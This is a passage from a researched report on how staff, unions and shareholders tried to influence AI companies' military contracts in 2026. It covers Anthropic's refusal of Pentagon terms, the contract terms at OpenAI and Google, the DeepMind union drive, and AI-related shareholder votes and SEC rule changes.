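These alliances were new but small. Even if all thousand signatories had worked at Google, they would have been about 0.5% of its workforce, roughly a tenth of the share that opposed Maven. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed, far fewer than the 747 who had threatened to leave in 2023. Google, whose staff supplied most of the signatures, later signed a classified contract of its own.

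Some employees and investors also supported Anthropic in court. Lin's ruling cites a brief from 38 people in the AI field who said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which had pressed Microsoft over Israel, backed a brief in the Washington case.

At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, objected to domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation (Fortune (2026)).

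Some ChatGPT users also reacted by cancelling their accounts and moving to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder.

### The amended contract

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new wording. PC Gamer reported that Altman admitted the company should not have rushed the announcement. The table compares the contract language OpenAI has made public.

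| Subject | First version | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | Also no intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
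| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not mentioned | OpenAI says they would need a new agreement, but has quoted no clause |
| Autonomous weapons | Not directed independently where law, regulation or policy requires human control | No change announced |

The clause on bought data is the most valuable addition, because it covers a practice that Amodei had described as legal. People disagree about how much the rest binds the Pentagon. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow analysts to collect Americans' data while looking for something else. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, which would add almost nothing. The mention of bought data supports a broader reading, since buying it is generally lawful. In a dispute, OpenAI's right to end the contract might be more useful than a court's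 eventual interpretation, but only if OpenAI were willing to risk being treated as Anthropic was.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the changes but not yet formally signed them, and that Altman had approached Michael after a widespread backlash.

### What the pressure changed

Anthropic's refusal came from its management. Amodei had defended the two limits in emails to Michael since December, and there is no public sign that employees had to demand them. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI safety, so fear of losing them may have strengthened Amodei's resolve, but nobody involved has said so.

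OpenAI's leaders signed despite the letter, so staff did not win their main demand, but staff probably helped bring about the amendment. Altman's public post about the new clauses was originally written as a message to employees, which suggests that their objections mattered. However, customers were leaving at the same time, and Amodei had just given critics a precise example of what the first version failed to prevent, so the effects of these pressures cannot be separated.

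The concession also required little of either side, since the Pentagon said it had no plans for mass domestic surveillance and OpenAI kept the contract. It was the third step on the scale set out earlier, a limit written into a contract. The pressure did not change the published terms on weapons.

### The contracts released in September

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on deals worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed in July 2025. All four had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

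For Anthropic, the papers broadly match Amodei's public statements, in which he had boasted of the company's military work and objected to only two uses. Anyone who switched to Claude believing that Anthropic opposed military AI was mistaken.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in an updated contract that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document indicates that both sides agreed to the update on 6 February, three weeks before Altman announced the classified deal. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the released version was an early draft.

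The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI. It remains unclear whether the clause is in force. If it is, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it keeps full control over its safeguards, although a model that rarely refuses can still run alongside software that monitors its use. If the clause is not in force, as OpenAI maintains, the company resisted a Pentagon demand without any public campaign.

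By September, OpenAI's contract for classified networks was the only one released. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts, so outsiders could not check whether xAI had kept any limits.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The direct loss was at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

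The injunction prevented most of that. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely, but Lin credited the injunction for the lack of damage. The refusal also won Anthropic customers and admiration among its rivals' staff. A leaked internal memo, in which Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", put some of that goodwill at risk when the press published it. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

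Such a penalty changes the manager's choice described earlier, in which dropping a small contract left the company $25 million better off. If dropping it also risked a penalty of $2 billion, about the least that "multiple billions" can mean, the manager would keep the contract if the penalty seemed more than 1.25% likely, since 1.25% of $2 billion is $25 million. Employees at other labs would need far more leverage to win a refusal, even if the government never carried out the threat.

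### Who gained the business

OpenAI gained the most visible contract, but the Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than to sign with a competitor. Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that the dispute had made the department realise how heavily it depended on a single AI provider.

Smaller companies benefited from the Pentagon's search for other suppliers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports a surge of interest in Smack Technologies, a 19-person firm that makes planning software for the Marine Corps. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and got it within weeks of the dispute. Its chief executive suspected a connection but said he could not prove one.

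Although OpenAI could replace Claude in a contract within hours, government agencies still turned to Anthropic when it had a model they could not easily get elsewhere. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it, according to press reports cited in Lin's ruling.

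## 2025 and 2026: Google's classified contract and the DeepMind union

In April 2026, two months after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The promises that Google's staff had won in 2018 no longer prevented such a deal, because the company had withdrawn them in 2025.

### The end of the weapons pledge

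On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications that its AI Principles had ruled out, which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the lab who resigned over the Pentagon contract, responds that Google could help democracies by supporting some military uses and refusing others.

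As Turner understands the new policy, Google asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The 2018 principles had excluded weapons regardless of their benefits. But Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". That is hard to accept, because by weighing each case Google could approve a weapon that the 2018 principles would have forbidden.

DeepMind's founders had made stronger promises than Google's. By Hassabis's account in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the agreement under which they sold the lab to Google in 2014 barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 the lab, Hassabis and Jeff Dean also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

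In December 2025 Google announced that Gemini would power GenAI.mil, an unclassified service for the Pentagon's 3 million personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union's leaders were "deeply troubled", according to the *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025). But Google could still turn down an obvious weapons project without the pledge. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced. Google officially cited resourcing, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

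### What Google signed

Google signed the classified agreement, an amendment to an existing contract, at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the main terms. Reuters could not verify them but published a summary, which The Jerusalem Post carried. The table compares those terms with what OpenAI has published or said about its own contract.

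| Subject | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes |
| Domestic mass surveillance | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | No intentional use for it, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | Not directed independently where law or policy requires human control |
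| Safety filters | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion |
| Supplier's remedy | No right to veto lawful operational decisions | OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms |

Legal experts doubt that Google's clause on surveillance and weapons binds the Pentagon. The reported wording is that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. "Not intended for" records an expectation, and "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" that contracts normally use to create a duty. The oversight condition may also apply to both purposes, in which case the clause would not even discourage mass surveillance under human supervision. Since Google also gave up any right to veto lawful decisions, it would struggle to show that the Pentagon had broken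 the contract.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google's contract lacks even that guarantee. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

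Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard in Gemini that stops the government from doing something lawful. For example, if the model refused to help analysts identify everyone who attended a protest from location records the government had bought, officials could have Google change the filter, provided the request was lawful. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for such a term, because a filter that keeps the model from discussing explosives with the public would make it of little use to a bomb disposal unit. But the reported duty makes no exception for filters that block the two uses Google says it opposes.

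If, as Turner guesses, Gemini runs on isolated military servers with no connection to Google, the company might never learn of a misuse. OpenAI, by contrast, says it monitors its models.

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google also said it remained committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons. Google's managers could also argue that refusing would have risked the treatment Anthropic received and changed little for the military. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority (Tom's Hardware, *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon named it among eight companies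 with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

### The campaign against the contract

On the day Google signed the contract, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that nobody outside could check how the military used the models. The organisers said Google had proposed wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control, but they thought it was unenforceable because Pentagon policy stops outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

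An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Fortune that about 1,000 people had signed by early May. The researcher said many colleagues still did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them. Google answered the protest with a memo saying that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) attributes the response to Kent Walker, the president of global affairs.

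Turner had spent two months trying a different approach. He thought Google would not mind losing 100 research engineers but needed to keep Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal, and the two men met for lunch in March. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and rules for an internal review body. Hassabis sent them to senior policy staff, who had not given Turner an answer by the time Google signed.

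Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign, because if he had, the contract would contain something binding. This assumes the threat would have worked, which is the point in doubt. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon, but argues that Google could have refused the contract and perhaps acted jointly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

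The campaign may have slowed the negotiations. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, quoted by Turner, then reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, and that the brief had added to their concerns. The Maven protest was still hurting Google's military sales eight years later. It also gave executives a reason to prove that they would not withdraw again, which they could do by accepting a contract without a veto.

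### Resignations from June to October

Three employees are publicly known to have resigned over Google's military work. Turner left on 9 June without another job. Three days later, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned. Turner identifies the director as René Mayrhofer of Android platform security.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over her objections to Google's contracts with both the Pentagon and Israel. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). EconoTimes, citing the BBC, reports that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

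Dean left in August, as Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. The title of Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) gives other reasons for the lab's troubles, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

Liguori did win a concession for her colleagues by publishing her employment agreement, which barred DeepMind researchers from ever criticising the lab. The company is now looking to amend existing contracts, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. OpenAI made a similar concession over its exit agreements in 2024, and neither company had to give up a customer.

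### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

| Factor | 2018: Project Maven | 2026: classified Gemini contract |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,000 to 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| Workforce | About 85,000 | About 190,000 |
| Share who signed | 5% to 6% | About 0.5% |
| Contract value | $15 million to Google, with much more expected | Value of the amendment undisclosed; Google's 2025 Pentagon deal was worth up to $200 million |
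| Rivals | Amazon had competed for the work | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| Penalty for refusing | None known | The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| Internal forums | Large mailing lists and a social network | Google had closed many of them |
| Job security | AI engineers were scarce | Layoffs, and software that does some engineering work |

The signatures, workforce, rivals and Anthropic's label are documented, although the figure of 1,000 signatures comes from one unnamed researcher. The contract values are harder to compare, because $200 million is a ceiling that Google may never reach. How much the closed forums, layoffs and automation weakened the staff is a judgement made mostly by current and former employees.

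Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the closure of internal forums has made organising harder. Organising was still possible at DeepMind, where Turner's message in a discussion channel drew more than 125 heart reactions and he privately approached the people who had reacted. The smaller number of signatures could reflect the closed forums, fear of dismissal or the secrecy around the contract. Some employees may also have become more willing to support the military since 2018.

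Laura Nolan also said that layoffs have reduced workers' influence and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. The unnamed DeepMind researcher agreed that automation had made it harder to push back. This probably applies more to ordinary software engineers than to the people who build Gemini. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing researchers, though her sources include union organisers, who have a reason to emphasise their leverage.

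Refusal is also harder because Gemini is a general-purpose product. In 2018 an engineer could decline to work on Maven and move to another project. The Pentagon now buys a version of the same model that Google sells to everyone, so a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning also improves the military's tool. To avoid this, the researcher has to stop working on Gemini altogether.

Resignations on the scale of 2026 were unlikely to change an executive's calculation. Suppose Google received the full $200 million and kept 20% of it, or $40 million, as profit. If each resignation cost Google $1 million, the figure invented earlier for illustration, more than 40 people would have to leave over the contract before dropping it made financial sense, even if the government imposed no penalty. Turner's plan depended on Dean being worth more to Google than 40 ordinary engineers, which is plausible,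 but it left the whole decision to one person.

### The union drive in London

DeepMind staff in Britain began organising after Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) describes the request as a bid to form the first union at a frontier lab. Recognition means that an employer agrees, or is legally required, to negotiate with a union representing a group of its workers.

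The organisers want Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). They also want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Managers could accept this second demand more easily, because individuals could withdraw without ending a contract. But a company could not promise a government steady service if whole teams refused at once.

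According to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), its members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. That figure does not measure support among the rest of the staff. Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, which opened a period of 20 working days that the two sides could extend (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)).

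The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith, had listened to staff on both sides and respected their right to make an informed decision about joining a union.

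### How the ballot would work

Before ordering a ballot, the committee has to decide whether the unions have enough support. British law normally requires at least 10% of the proposed group to be union members. WIRED puts the group at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 employees in London, so the unions would need about 100 to 120 members.

The employer and the unions may also disagree about whom the group should include, in which case the committee decides. It was due to do so in a case involving the Wikimedia Foundation's British staff. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives 29 October as the hearing date and 20 November as the expected decision date. A similar dispute at DeepMind could delay a ballot by weeks.

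To win the ballot, the unions need more votes for recognition than against. Under the rules that the Employment Rights Act 2025 set out to replace, at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote yes, which meant 400 votes in a group of 1,000. Without that threshold, 151 votes would be enough if only 300 people voted. The organisers hope that more than half will take part, since a union that won with so few votes would find it hard to threaten a strike. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote soon but gave no date.

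Another union, Prospect, is recruiting at Google. In November, days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces, Google let Prospect into its British offices, which have more than 7,000 staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The access agreement lets Prospect recruit but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it.

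### What Google would have to negotiate

Winning the ballot would not give staff a legal right to bargain over which customers the company serves. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer that has to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on a wider list. The employer does not have to reach an agreement. If the two sides cannot settle how to conduct the negotiations, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose a procedure that courts will enforce.

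DeepMind's managers have reportedly told the organisers that bargaining covers only holiday pay and hours. Compulsory bargaining also covers pay in general, but the managers are right that it excludes the choice of customers. It also excludes a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. The unions could win either demand only through a voluntary agreement, and Google has shown no sign of offering one.

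The staff would have more freedom to strike than to force negotiations on these subjects. British law protects unions that organise strikes over working conditions or the allocation of work, if they hold a proper ballot and give notice. A strike to win a right to refuse assignments would probably qualify. A strike solely to make Google stop working with the Pentagon would be much riskier legally, because a court could treat it as political. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant work, but added that DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

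## 2026: votes at founder-controlled companies and the plan to end Rule 14a-8

On 5 June 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rejected a proposal for the company to report on the risks of governments using its cloud and AI. Google had signed its classified contract with the Pentagon less than six weeks earlier. Shareholders also rejected every other AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta that season. In September the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which had put nearly all of those proposals on the ballot.

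### Norway's fund backs a request at Alphabet

More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, supported the request. They wanted to know how gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let its products help governments carry out "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting", and they cited Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's stock, or 0.05% of the company. The group's most important ally was Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, which announced before the meeting that it would vote in favour.

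Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. Google had reportedly just signed an agreement giving up any right to veto the Pentagon's lawful decisions. Alphabet's board answered that it already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for privacy and security and that its disclosures were sufficient. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, which had also campaigned against the Microsoft proposal in 2025, argued that the request singled out Israel.

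The proposal at Alphabet won 6.0% of the vote, or about 19% without the shares that carry extra votes. Most outside votes therefore went against it, even with Norway's support. A similar request at Microsoft had won 26% six months earlier, but Microsoft had by then confirmed that a customer had misused its services, while Alphabet had made no such admission.

### The results at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

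The percentages below exclude abstentions and come from the vote counts in each company's Form 8-K. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, reproduces Alphabet's counts. The last column is an estimate that excludes Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong mostly to founders.

| Company | Request | Official support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
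| Alphabet | Report on use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Report on climate goals and data centres | 7.4% | 23% |
| Alphabet | Report on government use of its cloud and AI | 6.0% | 19% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta | Report on use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
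| Meta | Report on climate commitments | 6.9% | 22% |
| Meta | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Meta | Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 14% |
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | One class of shares |
| Amazon | Create a workers' advisory council on AI | 0.0% | One class of shares |

Glass Lewis puts average support for AI proposals at the three companies at 7.6%, which matches the average of ten of the twelve results in the table. It apparently leaves out Alphabet's proposal on government customers and Meta's on human rights, so the figure is weak evidence of what investors think of sales to armies and police.

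The 2026 average also exaggerates the fall from 9.8% in 2025. The proposal for a workers' council at Amazon received 49,093 votes out of 7.9 billion, and without it the average would be 8.5%. At least four proposals were on the ballot in both years. Support fell from 20.1% to 18.4% for the proposal on Amazon's data centres and from about 8% to 7% for the one on Alphabet's climate goals. It barely changed for the two on AI data (12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta). Most of the decline therefore came from new or less popular proposals.

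*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 AI proposals across all US companies by June, up from 12 in 2024. Median support was about 10%, and none won a majority.

### How much outside shareholders can win

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A carries one vote per share, Class B ten and Class C none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52.7% of the votes. The stock Google pays its employees is Class C, so it gives them no votes at the annual meeting.

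The most that outside shareholders could have won in 2026 follows from three numbers:

1. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal, counting abstentions.
2. Class B shares carried 8.36 billion votes.
3. That leaves 4.01 billion votes for everyone else, which is 32.4% of the total.

A proposal that all Class B holders oppose can therefore win at most about 32% of the vote, even if every other voter supports it. A proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31.2%, or about 96% of outside votes. The same request at Meta won 26.5%, or about 85% of outside votes.

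The proposal on AI data received 1.51 billion votes at Alphabet. That is 12.2% of the 12.37 billion votes cast, but 38% of the 4.01 billion that did not come from Class B.

Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the 38% figure assumes that Class B holders voted all their shares against. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this method conservative, but it gives the highest level of outside support that the official count allows. If some Class B holders did not vote or voted in favour, the true figure is lower.

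The method also counts every Class B holder as an insider, though directors and executives own only 92% of the Class B shares. If the holders of the other 8% were counted as outsiders who voted no, outside support would fall from 38% to 32%.

Estimates can differ by more than that. One proposal asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class, which would make most of this guesswork unnecessary (PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). It officially won 20% of the vote. Excluding Class B shares, support was 65%, based on the counts in Meta's filing. Glass Lewis describes the result as near-majority support, which may be because it counted every share once, including the founder's. That method gives about 48%. Neither method is wrong, but a campaigner will naturally quote the higher number.

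Alphabet's board defends the share structure as a source of strategic flexibility, and investors knew about it when they bought the stock. The structure makes deployment decisions depend on a few people whom neither staff nor investors can remove. This does not always favour deployment, since a founder with majority control could refuse a military contract that every other shareholder wanted.

### Palantir

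Palantir gives its founders even firmer control. Besides Class A and Class B shares, it has Class F shares, through which Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel hold 49.999999% of the votes.

In December 2025 the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, asked Palantir to publish an assessment of how its products affect human rights. Their proposal cited the immigration agency ICE, which used the company's AI to find migrants for detention and deportation, and police forces that used its software to predict crime.

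New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees investments for the city's five pension funds, made a similar request about ICE that February in his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026). Levine pointed out that in 2020 Palantir had "purposefully" declined to work for the agency's deportation arm, and that according to press reports it had since expanded its involvement there. If those reports are right, Palantir dropped a limit it had set for itself, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

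The board opposed the sisters' proposal. It said the assessment would produce no "materially useful information" and cited its duty of confidentiality to customers. It also considered the press coverage misleading.

Shareholders voted on 3 June. Support was about 13%, according to Palantir's Form 8-K as cited by Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which helped the sisters with the campaign. PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* gives 12.47%. Global Sisters Report noted that shareholders also rejected a second request for a human rights review.

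Investor Advocates for Social Justice calculated non-insider support at 56%. It excluded all Class F shares and the Class A and B shares that the proxy statement attributes to insiders, assuming that all of them were voted no. As at Alphabet, that assumption gives the highest possible figure for the remaining voters. But the proxy statement may not identify every holder close to the founders, and if those holders voted no, support among investors independent of the founders was higher.

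Even with these doubts, the result is unusual, because none of the AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta that year came near a majority of outside votes. Norway's fund, the New York City pension funds and CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund, all voted for the assessment. How the biggest index funds voted is unknown. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own more than 22% of Palantir, and BlackRock and Vanguard had opposed nearly all shareholder proposals in 2025.

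Palantir still refuses to carry out the assessment, and says its confidentiality agreements prevent it. Those agreements do constrain the company, since an intelligence agency will not want its supplier to publish how the agency uses the software. However, the proposal let Palantir omit proprietary information, and confidentiality limits what the company can publish more than what it can examine. Palantir could have given the full assessment to its independent directors and released a summary.

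Some investors have stopped trying to persuade Palantir. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its shares. But the sisters filed their proposal again in October 2026, for the 2027 meeting.

### The thresholds for trying again

Whether a proposal can be resubmitted also depends on its official support, which counts the founders' votes. The table shows the share of the outside vote needed to meet each threshold if all insiders vote no. Palantir's ceiling is about 23% because the two published results, 13% of all votes and 56% of outside votes, imply that outsiders cast about 23% of the total.

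| Votes held so far | Official support needed | Outside support needed at Alphabet (ceiling 32.4%) | At Meta (ceiling 31%) | At Palantir (ceiling about 23%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| Two | 15% | 46% | 48% | 65% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% | 81% | Out of reach |

The proposal on AI data has failed twice at Alphabet. It won 12% in the second vote, below the 15% it needed to qualify to return, so the company can leave it out in 2027 even though more than a third of outside votes supported it. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says the proposal does qualify, but it wrongly applies the 15% threshold after three years.) Meta can exclude its version too.

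Alphabet could probably exclude every other AI proposal it faced in 2026 except the one on government customers. That proposal cleared 5%, which is enough to prevent exclusion unless the company treats it as a repeat of an earlier one. If it returns in 2027, its outside support will have to rise from 19% to 46% for it to get a third vote.

The sisters' proposal at Palantir easily passed the first threshold for resubmission. It would need nearly two-thirds of outside votes in 2027 to return in 2028. After a third vote, even unanimous outside support would not be enough to bring it back unless insiders changed their minds or more small investors voted.

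The thresholds make sense for a company with one class of shares, which should not have to print the same request every year when nine in ten votes go against it. But when the same percentage applies to every company, the founders' opposition counts as evidence that other shareholders have lost interest. Alphabet has used its power to exclude proposals sparingly, filing only one exclusion notice in each of the past two years.

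### Amazon's ballot without a referee

SEC staff stopped judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals in November 2025, citing a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance they had already published. By June 2026 companies had sent about 191 notices of proposals they meant to exclude, according to Zepralka and colleagues. Staff replied to 158 of these notices that they had no objection, without assessing the arguments.

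The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the "dire predictions" about the change had not come true (Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*). Across the market as a whole, companies did not exclude proposals at a much higher rate, which supports his claim. Zepralka and colleagues think the risk of a lawsuit made many companies cautious.

Amazon's ballot changed more. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. At the 2025 rate of one in three, shareholders would have voted on about two of them. Some of the seven may have been weak, and the sponsors could have sued, but a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC.

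According to an entry in PRI's database, investors had drafted a proposal about the misuse of Amazon's AI. The proposal mentioned a partnership between Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, and Flock, a camera network whose data ICE has used. No such proposal was on the 2026 ballot, so for a second year Amazon's shareholders had no vote on how customers use its technology.

Some investors blamed the members of Amazon's governance committee for the board's omission of shareholder proposals, a complaint set out in PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*. Based on the counts in Amazon's filing, about 10.0% of votes went against Rubinstein, 7.2% against Jamie Gorelick and 6.6% against Patricia Stonesifer, compared with 0.8% against Andy Jassy, the chief executive. The campaign probably had some effect, but all three committee members kept their seats by a wide margin.

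### The plan to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues mainly that Congress never gave it the power to make companies include shareholders' proposals in their proxy materials. Atkins had earlier called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule, arguing that the Securities Exchange Act is about disclosure.

The SEC also argues on policy grounds that many of the original justifications for the rule have proved wrong or matter less today, and that people now use the rule to influence relations between companies and shareholders in ways it was never meant for. In its view, the rule also forces a federal agency to interpret state corporate law and discourages states, companies and investors from working out their own arrangements.

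Voting results give some support to the SEC's case for ending Rule 14a-8. By June 2026, shareholders had passed 36 of the 425 proposals they had voted on that season. Hester Peirce, another commissioner, has said the SEC should protect investors from having to pay for proposals that do not aim to raise a company's value.

The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, Alphabet would save $490,000 on its ten proposals, which is trivial compared with its 2025 profit of $132 billion, though the cost would matter more to a small company.

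Opponents of the plan object that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie describes proposals as a cheap early warning and gives the example of proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. Proxy access spread from six companies to about 800, which is good evidence that advisory proposals can change how companies govern themselves. It is weaker evidence that AI proposals can work, because they have won far less support and ask for something investors find harder to value.

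A bigger loss for AI campaigners might be private agreements on disclosure, like those that investors reached with UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast. A company that no longer has to include a shareholder proposal in its proxy materials has less reason to make such an agreement.

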